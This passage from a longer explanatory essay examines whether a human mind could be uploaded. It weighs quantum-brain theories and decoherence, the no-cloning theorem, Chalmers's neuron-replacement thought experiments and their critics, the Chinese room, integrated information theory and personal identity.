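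The reply to the Lucas-Penrose argument succeeds. Gödel drew a more careful conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems people can never solve. His theorem doesn't establish which is true. The brain could still contain non-computable physics, but the argument is no reason to expect it.

### The microtubule theory

Penrose's argument requires more than a quantum computer in the brain, because quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines. He relies on collapse, the change from a superposition to a single result when someone makes a measurement. Textbooks treat the result as random, and physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real process. Penrose proposes that gravity causes collapse and that the outcome follows a non-computable rule, though he hasn't said what the rule is.

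With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located this process in microtubules, which are tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, describe the proposal. The wall of a microtubule consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, and each tubulin molecule can supposedly enter a superposition of two shapes. Mass bends spacetime, so two arrangements of the same mass correspond to two slightly different spacetimes. Penrose thinks such a superposition is unstable and collapses by itself after a time

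t ≈ ħ/E

where E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements differ. Bigger superpositions have a larger E and collapse sooner. Each collapse is supposed to produce a moment of experience and to influence which neurons fire. Hameroff and Penrose call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, "reduction" being another word for collapse.

In the 1990s they set t at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. This requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulin molecules, or a few thousand neurons' worth, according to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026). By the formula, E is then about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule at body temperature. Since 2014 they have used a collapse time of about 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then doesn't need to last nearly as long, but it has to include about 10¹⁵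 tubulin molecules, roughly fifty thousand times as many.

### How long a quantum state could last

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, illustrates it with a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule that hits the grain destroys the superposition for all practical purposes, because the way it bounces off depends on where the grain is. The collision barely slows the grain, but the molecule carries away nearly all the information about the grain's position. Decoherence is therefore much faster than friction for anything large.

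Tegmark applied this to a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is about 8 nanometres thick. The superposition would therefore put a million ions both inside and outside the cell. One collision with another ion or a water molecule is enough to record which side an ion is on, so even a single ion would stay in superposition for only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision with any one of them can destroy the neuron's superposition, which therefore lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, far less than the tenth of a millisecond or more that a neuron takes to fire.

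Tegmark considered a kink in electric charge travelling along a microtubule, and supposed it was in a superposition of two places at once. Even ignoring collisions with water and counting only the electric pull of the nearest ion, he calculated that the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short tube. Engineers cool and shield quantum computers to prevent such decoherence, but the brain is warm and wet. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) likewise treats decoherence as the weakest point in the case for a quantum brain.

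Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons can't be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but they reject Tegmark's figure for microtubules. They say nobody had proposed that kinks were in superposition. In Tegmark's formula, a superposition lasts longer if its two positions are closer together, and he used a distance of at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, each atomic nucleus is displaced by only about its own width, roughly ten million times less. Hagan and colleagues also allowed for water weakening electric forces and for positive and negative charges in tubulin partly cancelling. Their revised estimate is that the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

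That is still shorter than the original 25 milliseconds. They suggest that a protein gel encases bundles of microtubules while the quantum process runs, then liquefies to let signals in and out. This would raise the time to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They add that the cell's energy supply might sustain the quantum state, much as a steady energy supply keeps a laser going at room temperature.

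They rightly object that Tegmark's formula implies superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, which is the opposite of what physicists find. But their own figures come from a modified version of the same formula with the same fault, so the criticism undermines both sets of numbers. The tiny displacement is also a problem for the theory, because atoms in a warm protein move thousands of times further than the width of a nucleus. It's hard to see how arrangements that differ by so little could count as two shapes of a protein, let alone make a neuron fire.

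Tegmark also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on microtubules. If different thoughts correspond to different patterns of neural firing, a hidden quantum system can affect thought only by interacting with neurons, and that interaction makes it decohere. The argument seems right about superpositions of whole thoughts, but it doesn't rule out a hidden quantum computer that finishes a calculation and then outputs a classical answer, as laboratory quantum computers do. Such a computer would still have to stay isolated during the calculation.

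Direct measurements of decoherence times in microtubules would be better than more estimates, and Echternach (2026) calls for them in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*. He is sympathetic to the quantum view but says a link to consciousness is unproven.

### Experiments with light

Recent experiments have looked for quantum effects in microtubules by shining ultraviolet light on them. Their protein, tubulin, contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. If many tryptophans share one packet of energy, they can emit light together faster than any of them would alone, an effect called superradiance.

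Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, tested for superradiance using purified protein from pig brains in a salt solution at room temperature. They measured the quantum yield, the number of photons emitted for each photon absorbed. It was 12.4% for free tryptophan, 10.6% for tryptophan in separate tubulin molecules, and 17.6% in assembled microtubules. They corrected the microtubule figure for scattered light, and it could be 15.7% or 19.5% depending on the correction. At a second wavelength, which only tryptophan absorbs, the yield rose less, from 10.9% in tubulin to 14.7% in microtubules.

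Superradiance would produce a higher yield, but a higher yield could also mean that the tryptophans lose less energy as heat. Babcock and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely, but they didn't measure how quickly the light fades, which they would also need to do to settle the question. They studied the larger structures, including bundles of microtubules like those in nerve fibres, only in simulations. In one simulation, the brightest state of a large structure emitted light about 3,600 times faster than a single tryptophan. Adding a realistic amount of disorder cut this to about 20 times.

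If the result holds up, tryptophans in a warm protein can briefly act together when ultraviolet light excites them. That wouldn't show that tubulin enters a superposition of two shapes or that gravity collapses the superposition. The inside of a skull is also very dark, and although cells emit extremely faint light of their own, Babcock and colleagues say its connection with these networks is far from clear.

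Kalra and colleagues (2023) measured how far energy travels between tryptophans in a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance they found as 6.6 nanometres normally, 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another anaesthetic, etomidate. The theory predicts that anaesthetics should interfere with quantum processes in microtubules. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin molecule, far smaller than a state that spans thousands of neurons. Anaesthetics might also change how energy moves through a protein without that contributing to loss of consciousness.

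### Experiments with anaesthetics

If anaesthetics work by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They repeatedly gave the rats the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016), and the average time increased for seven of the eight. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

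But the drug sessions always came after the sessions without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer after about 70 days of sessions. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that tolerance added 40 seconds in the main experiment, which wouldn't explain a rise of 69 seconds. But that rise depends partly on eight outlying measurements. Without them, its 95% confidence interval is about 13 to 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of that range. A group of rats given dummy injections on the same schedule would have helped separate the drug's effect from tolerance.

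A 2025 study supports the basic finding, reporting that other microtubule drugs changed mice's sensitivity to isoflurane. Ma and Wang say it broadly replicates the rat result. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory behind the rat study, calls it a dramatic confirmation.

So microtubules probably play some part in how isoflurane works. This fits the ordinary view of the brain, because microtubules carry supplies along neurons, including to synapses. Khan and colleagues accept that classical theories could fit their results. Isoflurane also acts on other parts of the cell. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice with an altered version of that receptor, which isoflurane doesn't activate, resisted the anaesthetic. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reviews evidence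 that isoflurane also interferes with mitochondria, which supply the energy that synapses need.

### Nuclear spins and brain scans

None of these experiments changes a quantum property without changing anything else. Swapping one isotope of an element for another comes closer, because the two have almost the same chemistry but their nuclei can have different spins. Nuclear spin is a quantum property that normally has little effect on chemical reactions.

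The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the spins of phosphorus nuclei carry quantum information in the brain. In his proposal, small clusters of calcium and phosphate would protect the spins, perhaps for seconds or minutes, and entangled clusters in different neurons could make those neurons release their transmitters together. Ma and Wang describe a test in which researchers anaesthetised mice and injected their brains with calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, or calcium-40, which has none. The two might have different effects if spin mattered, but both made the anaesthesia lighter, with no significant difference between them. This result counts against the proposal, though Fisher's main claim is about phosphorus. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in such clusters.

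Xenon is an anaesthetic, and in mice its isotopes with nuclear spin were less potent than those without. If other laboratories confirm this, it would be evidence that spin affects something anaesthesia depends on. The effect wouldn't require the brain to be a quantum computer, because spin can alter the rate of certain reactions between molecules with unpaired electrons. Some researchers think birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through reactions of this kind.

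In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported brain-scan signals that rose and fell with the heartbeat. They interpreted these signals as signs of entanglement. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication. They conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet convincingly meets their three tests: that its physics could work in a brain, that it explains experience, and that experiments can distinguish it from classical theories.

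Proteins show quantum effects, and some of these may be useful to cells. But *What is quantum biology?* treats it as an open question whether relevant quantum effects exist in biology at scales much larger than a few nanometres. To show that thinking depends on a quantum effect, researchers would have to disrupt that effect without disturbing the cell's ordinary chemistry, and find that thinking changed in a way classical models couldn't explain. Nobody has done this. Such a result would be evidence that the brain uses quantum computation, but Penrose's non-computable rule would need separate evidence.

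### Whether anyone could copy a quantum brain

William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek proved in 1982 that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. *Information and brain* (Kycia, 2021) gives the proof and applies it to mind uploading.

Suppose a machine takes a qubit and a blank and produces two copies of the qubit. It turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so given (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 the machine must produce

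(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

But two genuine copies would be

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)

The machine's output is an entangled state whose two measurement results always match. The results from two copies would differ half the time, so the machine can't exist.

The no-cloning theorem allows people to copy a *known* quantum state, because someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again. It also allows a machine to copy a state that must be either |0⟩ or |1⟩. That is why people can copy computer files, even though the chips that store them obey quantum theory.

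If the brain stores everything that matters as classical information, as a computer file does, for instance in the strengths of its synapses, the no-cloning theorem does not prevent uploading. A good enough scanner could in principle read the information without changing the brain. The original and the copy would then both exist and develop separately. Kycia considers this classical case the most probable.

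If a person's mind depends on an unknown quantum state, nobody could back up the person, or scan them without changing the original. It might still be possible to move the state, since physicists can already transfer an unknown quantum state from one particle to another by quantum teleportation. This destroys the state of the first particle, so only one version of the person would exist at a time, and there would be no question of which was the original. The upload would need a quantum computer to receive it, because measuring a qubit yields only a 0 or a 1 and loses the rest of its state.

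Kycia also considers a brain that holds both classical and quantum information. A scanner could copy the classical part but only transfer the quantum part. Whether the copy would be good enough depends on whether the quantum part matters to the mind.

Decoherence is a good reason to expect that the brain stores information classically. A water molecule that bounces off an ion carries away a record of the ion's position, in effect copying that information. If Tegmark's estimates are even roughly right, the surroundings do this to every neuron far faster than the neuron can fire. Any information the brain stores for longer than this copying takes must survive being copied constantly, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent a scanner from copying it too.

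## Thought experiments about minds on other hardware

If the brain stores its information classically, quantum theory doesn't prevent a machine from copying it, but the copy might still have no mind. Step 4 of Deutsch's argument, that a mind could run on other hardware, also needs the premise of substrate independence, which says that having a mind depends on a system's organisation, not its material.

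Nobody can test that premise directly. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in calling a creature conscious if it feels like something to be that creature. No instrument detects this, and an accurate upload of someone who says "I'm conscious" would say so too, whether or not it was conscious.

Philosophers can use thought experiments to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Galileo used one against the belief that heavier things fall faster. If that were true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair should fall faster than either stone alone because it weighs more. Galileo could find this contradiction without dropping anything, but he couldn't have learned how fast stones fall that way. Thought experiments about consciousness have the same limit. In *Absent Qualia,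 Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) presents his thought experiments as arguments about plausibility, and accepts that an opponent can reject the conclusion by believing something strange.

### Many ways to build the same organisation

In the 1960s many philosophers thought each kind of mental state was a kind of brain state, so that pain was a certain activity in human neurons. Hilary Putnam objected that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very different from ours. He suggested that a state counts as pain because of its role. Injury causes it, and it makes the animal pull away and avoid the same thing later. This view is called functionalism. The idea that very different physical systems can have the same mental state is called multiple realisability.

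Seth points out that multiple realisability doesn't mean that every material can support a mind. Octopuses have neurons too, so they are evidence that the wiring can vary, but not that a mind can exist without neurons.

To extend this reasoning from octopuses to computers, philosophers need a more exact idea of organisation. Chalmers describes a system's organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and the rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states and on any inputs. For example, a system might have two components that are each on or off, and at every tick each component takes the state the other just had. Two neurons could have this organisation, and so could two people holding up cards.

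The philosopher Ned Block imagined the whole population of China doing what the neurons in one brain do, and thought it bizarre to suppose this would create an extra mind. Chalmers replies that 100 billion neurons do create a mind, even though that seems just as bizarre.

The description also has to be detailed enough. Block's best-known example is a machine that converses for an hour by looking up every reply in a table people wrote in advance. If the other speaker types 1,000 characters on a 30-key keyboard, the table needs about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, so nobody could build it. If it existed, it would give the same answers as a person, but Block is confident it wouldn't be conscious. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* also treats a giant lookup table as probably too different from us inside.

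### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip receives the same electrical and chemical inputs as the neuron it replaces and produces the same outputs. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can communicate digitally, so the chips need chemical signals only at the edges of the silicon region. If other cells in the brain matter, the surgeons replace those too.

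Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, *qualia*. Chalmers's fading qualia argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the all-silicon brain has no experience, although its organisation matches yours.
2. Between your brain and that one is a series of brains, each with one more chip than the last, and all with the same organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades gradually.
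4. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would make the difference between rich experience and none. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has only faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees pale pink where you would see bright red. But his organisation is the same as yours, so he says and believes that the players' shirts are bright red.
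6. A rational person who is paying attention can't be so wrong about his own experience.
7. So experience neither disappears nor fades, and the all-silicon brain has it after all.

The argument resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time, but it doesn't depend on denying in-between cases. Chalmers accepts that experience could come in degrees, but he objects to the kind of person Joe would have to be.

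This leaves open whether the silicon brain might see blue where you see red. Chalmers answers that with the dancing qualia argument:

1. Suppose the silicon brain does see blue.
2. Compare the brains that are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% silicon. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbours in this list must have noticeably different experiences.
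3. Those two differ only in one tenth of the brain. Surgeons give the first one a spare silicon circuit for that tenth, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips.
4. Each flip of the switch changes the person's experience, and the colours "dance" back and forth.
5. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the person doesn't react and forms no new belief about the colours.
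6. Someone who is paying attention would notice such a large change.
7. So the silicon brain sees red, as you do.

Chalmers chose a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. He admits that the argument can't rule out tiny differences in experience, such as between two nearly identical reds. He also points out that the molecules in everyone's brain change all the time, so if experience depended on such details, our own qualia might already be changing without our noticing.

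Someone might one day build the switch, but the experiment wouldn't settle much. The person would report that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks this report would be hard to dispute, but his critics would expect it too, because the same circuits would produce the words.

Deutsch described a similar case to Patel, in which surgeons add an artificial part instead of replacing a biological one. The patient was born without the part of the brain needed for love, and Deutsch said that with the artificial part this person could feel it. But the rest of the brain is still biological, and the feeling might arise there, just as someone with a cochlear implant hears with a biological brain. The example makes it plausible that an artificial part can perform the function of one brain region, but Deutsch needs something like Chalmers's argument to extend this to a whole brain.

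The conclusion of that argument is also only that if two systems have the same detailed organisation, they have the same experiences. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that this could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. Anyone who hopes to upload a mind must also show that a computer can have that organisation.

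### Could a chip do exactly what a neuron does?

Several critics deny that the brain's organisation would stay the same as chips replaced its neurons. Penrose's microtubule theory implies that it would change, because in his theory neurons do something no chip could compute. Other critics reach the same conclusion without relying on new physics.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that it makes no sense to speak of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. A chip might respond a millisecond later than a neuron, or two events that used to coincide might happen at slightly different times. These are small differences in what the system does, so two systems made of different materials can only be more or less alike. If chips gradually replaced neurons, experience could change "First a little, then a lot"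 as the differences added up.

Chalmers replied at the talk that a neuron given the same input twice will respond slightly differently, so a chip only needs to stay within the neuron's range of possible responses. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so comparing single responses misses effects that build up over time.

The order in which two neurons fire can determine whether the synapse between them gets stronger or weaker. A chip that was always one millisecond late might stay within the normal range on every pulse and still, over months, cause the wrong changes in its connections with neighbouring neurons. Engineers could measure and correct a constant delay, but only if they knew that it mattered.

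Godfrey-Smith is right that no duplicate would be perfect. But your own brain isn't a perfect duplicate of what it was yesterday, and you don't suspect that you've lost conscious experience since then. So some differences are harmless, and his argument doesn't identify the harmful ones. He acknowledges this. He claims only that we don't *have* to accept substrate independence, and says a computer might still reproduce everything that matters much.

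Seth gives more specific reasons for doubt, some of them from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, which ties their signals to their metabolism. Cao thinks evolution has made the brain's functions depend so thoroughly on its chemistry that silicon probably couldn't perform them.

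These facts are a serious problem for tiny chips inside a living head. They are less of a problem for a program that simulates the whole tissue, because the program can represent nitric oxide and oxygen compounds as numbers. Seth says there might be too many locations even to simulate, but this would increase the computing power needed without making the simulation impossible.

Seth also borrows an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software is "immortal", because it gives the same results on any suitable machine, but keeping every 0 and 1 exact takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so Seth suspects that any computations they do are "mortal", tied to the tissue that does them. That would explain why nobody can read a program off a brain. Even if he is right, a machine that uses more energy might still reproduce what the tissue does, though Seth would answer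 that it would do so only approximately, and with different computations.

Seth calls a coarse description of a system informationally closed if its current state is enough to determine the probabilities of its next state. The description used in an emulation must have this property. Seth and other researchers have developed ways to measure how close a system comes to it. If these measurements showed that neural firing is nearly closed, an emulation could ignore most of the underlying chemistry.

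Chalmers replies to all these doubts that if silicon can't do what neurons do, the silicon brain doesn't have the same organisation, so his principle doesn't apply to it. Seth answers that imagining a perfect chip teaches us little if there are good reasons to think such a chip is impossible. Chalmers's reply defends his principle, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to be uploaded, who needs the chip or the program to exist.

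### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

Other critics accept the perfect chips but reject the premise that Joe would notice a change in his experience. Block thinks the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the brain's material, it does change as the chips go in, and pointing out that the person's behaviour stays the same is no reply, because nobody disputes that. Seth adds that someone's experience can change without their experiencing the change, since people often fail to notice large changes in a scene in front of them. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that the dancing qualia argument relies on an equivocation.

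Chalmers discusses people who are blind but insist they can see. He says something has gone wrong with how they form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. He could say something similar about the unnoticed changes. People usually miss them because their attention is elsewhere, but Joe is looking straight at the shirts.

That is a fair answer about the known cases, but they can't settle the matter. Chalmers's evidence is that rational, attentive people generally judge their own experience correctly, and all of those people have brains made of neurons. If the material did matter, this rule might fail in the first person with a half-silicon brain, and we could not have predicted this from past observations.

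John Searle suggested that the person *would* notice. As the chips go in, you want to cry out that you're going blind, but you hear your own voice calmly say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that your horror would have to exist somewhere in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in a person who feels fine, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are horrified. Unless beliefs are independent of everything the brain does, the belief that you are going blind has nowhere to exist. This reply defeats Searle's version but not Block's, in which Joe's beliefs stay the same but are false.

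### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Searle's most famous argument, from 1980, is about programs in general. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and copies out other shapes in reply, and the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

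The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as you understand English even though none of your neurons do. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His opponents say that his head would then hold two minds, one running very slowly on top of the other.

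Chalmers connects Searle's room to gradual replacement. In his version, a tiny person rather than a chip takes over each neuron's job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work with a huge pile of paper. If the organisation survives each step, the argument about Joe applies again, and the experiences belong to the whole system of records and rules. The person doing the paperwork is no more likely to have those experiences than Searle is to understand the Chinese.

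A person who updated one neuron's record a second would need about 2,700 years to update all 86 billion once. If the simulation has to update every record a thousand times for each second of brain activity, one second of thought would take about 2.7 million years. Most people's intuition that nobody in the room understands comes from picturing a man with a book and a few slips of paper, so it isn't much evidence about a process like this one. The calculation also gives no reason to think the paper understands anything.

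Searle also often said that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, agrees that simulations don't preserve wetness, but says they do preserve properties that depend only on organisation. For example, a simulated computer is a computer. If his replacement argument succeeds, consciousness is also one of these properties, so a simulation would preserve it.

Block is unsure whether consciousness is more like reasoning or like freezing. He told the Mindscape Podcast in January 2026 that a machine that does the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but that a machine can do the computations for freezing without anything freezing. The host, the physicist Sean Carroll, objected that a simulated person in a simulated storm would say they were getting wet. Seth answers that this objection assumes the simulated person can feel anything, which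 is the point in dispute. He's right, but the storm example doesn't support his view either, because it shows that some properties are lost in a simulation without showing whether consciousness is one of them.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the state of the whole system constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. In the theory, a system with no integration has a Φ of zero and no experience.

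In the two-component system described earlier, A and B swap states at each tick. If A and B are neurons wired to each other, each directly affects the other, and cutting the wires would stop the swapping. If a laptop simulates them, two memory cells hold their states, and the processor reads both and writes them back in swapped positions. The cells don't affect each other directly, and the processor would use the same few circuits to simulate a million neurons or a storm. According to Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how those circuits and cells physically affect one another, and an ordinary computer has very little integration whatever program it runs. The theory therefore implies that an upload on such a machine would talk exactly like the original but experience almost nothing.

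Tononi's theory allows artificial minds on other hardware. A machine with a physical component for every neuron, wired together as the neurons were, might have a high Φ. So Tononi's supporters object mainly to the stage at which a program on a central computer replaces the separate chips. They must accept either that experience fades during that stage while the person goes on describing it as vivid, or that it disappears suddenly. The theory permits sudden jumps, because only the most integrated system in a region counts as conscious, and a small change can make a different system the most integrated.

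The strongest criticism is based on the same fact about behaviour. For any network with loops, someone can build a loop-free network that gives the same outputs over a fixed period, though it usually needs many more components. The loop-free network has a Φ of zero, so the theory implies that it is unconscious, yet no behavioural test could distinguish it from the original. Critics conclude that nobody could confirm what the theory implies about such cases. Its supporters answer that they test it on human brains, where people can report their experience, and then extend it to other systems. Anyone who extends a theory from brains to computers, including a functionalist, has to do the same.

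### Mechanisms and living cells

Block, Godfrey-Smith and Seth suspect that something in biology is necessary for consciousness, but they disagree about what it is.

Block distinguishes a role from its realiser. Adding is a role, and an abacus and a calculator realise it by different mechanisms. In his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which *Does consciousness require biology?* summarises, he suggests that consciousness might need both the brain's computations and the mechanisms that carry them out. He doesn't think the material itself matters, so neurons built with different ions would be fine if they worked in a similar way. One candidate mechanism is the constant conversion between electrical signals within neurons and chemical signals between them. He calls this speculation and gives each side a 50% chance.

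Godfrey-Smith doubts that this conversion is special to consciousness. He thinks complex nervous systems probably needed chemical synapses because purely electrical ones are hard to rewire through experience. He points instead to the slower electrical rhythms that spread across whole brain regions. In one experiment, researchers showed fruit flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at a different rate, so they could tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies usually preferred the large one. When the researchers paired the small object with activity in a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more, and the brain's own rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with its flicker.

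The experiment is good evidence that such rhythms are linked to attention in animals very unlike us. It doesn't show that experience needs a real electric rhythm rather than a program that computes one. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need hardware more like a nervous system than today's computers are, though the machine might not have to be alive.

Seth goes furthest, because he thinks that probably only living things are conscious. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, which a computer doesn't do. He also thinks that emotions are the brain's best guesses about the state of the body, which it makes to keep the body alive. In his view, the processes behind experience extend down to the chemistry that keeps an organism alive, so no level of the brain is pure software.

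Seth may well be right about where emotions come from, but a process can begin in one kind of system and later run in another, as arithmetic did. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that many proposed links between biology and consciousness don't settle whether an artificial system could be conscious. To settle the question, Seth would need to show that consciousness requires life, and he says his arguments don't prove that. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 70% of whom expected conscious AI by 2100.

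Block suggests testing an AI for experience by training it on text that excludes anything written from a first-person point of view. If the AI developed such a point of view anyway, he would take that as some evidence of experience. The test can't help with uploads, because an upload would inherit the original person's way of talking about experience.

### Would the upload be you?

A conscious upload of you might still be a different person. Chalmers compares it to a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills you, you don't survive as the twin. So substrate independence doesn't guarantee that you would survive an upload.

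The answer may depend on the procedure. In destructive scanning, technicians preserve a brain, slice it up, record its structure and run the result. A gentler scanner, which nobody knows how to build, would make a copy while the original lived on. In gradual uploading, artificial parts take over bit by bit. Chalmers follows a man called Dave through all three, and his arguments come down to four claims:

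- Dave survives if surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month for 100 months.
- If he survives that, he also survives an instant upload that destroys his brain.
- If a scanner copies Dave without harming him, the copy isn't Dave.
- If the copy isn't Dave when his brain survives, it isn't Dave when the scan destroys his brain.

Each claim sounds reasonable, but they can't all be true, because the first two imply that Dave survives destructive scanning and the last two imply that he doesn't.

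If Dave doesn't survive the gradual procedure, then either one particular replacement kills him or he dies by degrees. It's hard to believe that one replacement kills him, since it could be as small as a single neuron, and neurons die in all of us. Small losses could add up, since if each step kept 99% of whatever matters, 100 steps would keep only about 37%. But it's unclear what Dave would be losing, since his memories, character and stream of experience all continue. Our brains also replace much of their matter over the years, and few people think that this gradually kills them.

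Someone could instead accept gradual uploading and reject the instant kind. People often say that a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks one by one, while a new ship built to the same plan is only a duplicate. Perhaps the intermediate stages similarly preserve Dave's identity. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for people who see destructive scanning as death. But surgeons could speed up the gradual procedure from years to hours to seconds, and no particular speed seems to be the one at which it would start to kill Dave.

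A break in the stream of consciousness doesn't by itself show that a person has died, because people can survive a complete break in brain activity. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) gives good evidence of this in *Killed by bad philosophy*. To repair some bulging arteries in the brain, surgeons cool the patient to about 10°C and stop the blood flow. Signalling between neurons halts for up to an hour, and hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to live normally. Hayworth concludes that a person is a set of memories, skills and habits of perception, and that any system with the same set is that person. But these patients wake up with the brain they had before, so the operation can't show that they would survive in a different one.

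Derek Parfit's work casts doubt on the third claim, that a copy made beside the living Dave isn't Dave. Parfit discussed a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into different bodies, where both work. The original can't be identical to both resulting people, because they aren't identical to each other. Yet if only one of them existed, we would normally say the original had survived, and the existence of the other hardly turns that survival into death. Parfit concluded that continuity of memory, character and intention matters, rather than identity. This continuity can hold between one person and two successors, and it comes in degrees. On this view survival isn't all-or-nothing, and someone who knows every fact about an upload may find that there is no further fact about whether the original person survived. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for people who hope to survive destructive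 scanning.

The last response is that whether you survive as the upload depends on what happens to the original. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, defends the closest-continuer theory, on which you survive as whichever later being is most closely connected to you, provided the connection is close enough. You become the upload if the scan destroys your brain, but you remain in your old body if your brain survives. This fits most people's first reactions to both cases. It also means that whether you wake up inside the computer could depend on whether a body in the next room is still alive, which seems like the wrong sort of fact to decide it.

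Deutsch thinks he is a running program and would travel wherever it ran next. His example on Conversations with Tyler (2021) was a Star Trek transporter, which rebuilds the traveller's body out of ordinary matter, so it doesn't require substrate independence, although his view of himself implies it. He also specified that the program stops running at the original location, which excludes the case he is unsure about, where a copy is made while the original lives. Even with the original gone, he said he certainly wouldn't want to be the first to use the machine.

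Philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that a transporter using new matter would let the traveller survive, and 31% that it would kill them. Their answers varied with their theories of personal identity. Survival was the choice of 67% of those who thought that psychological continuity makes someone the same person, compared with 12% of those who thought it takes the same living organism or brain.

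No experiment could decide between these theories, because they all predict that the upload will remember being Dave and say that it *is* Dave. Chalmers would be happy to upload gradually but would hesitate before a destructive scan. His caution makes sense, since gradual uploading counts as survival under more theories. Unfortunately, many people expect destructive scanning to become possible first.

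### If people could be copied

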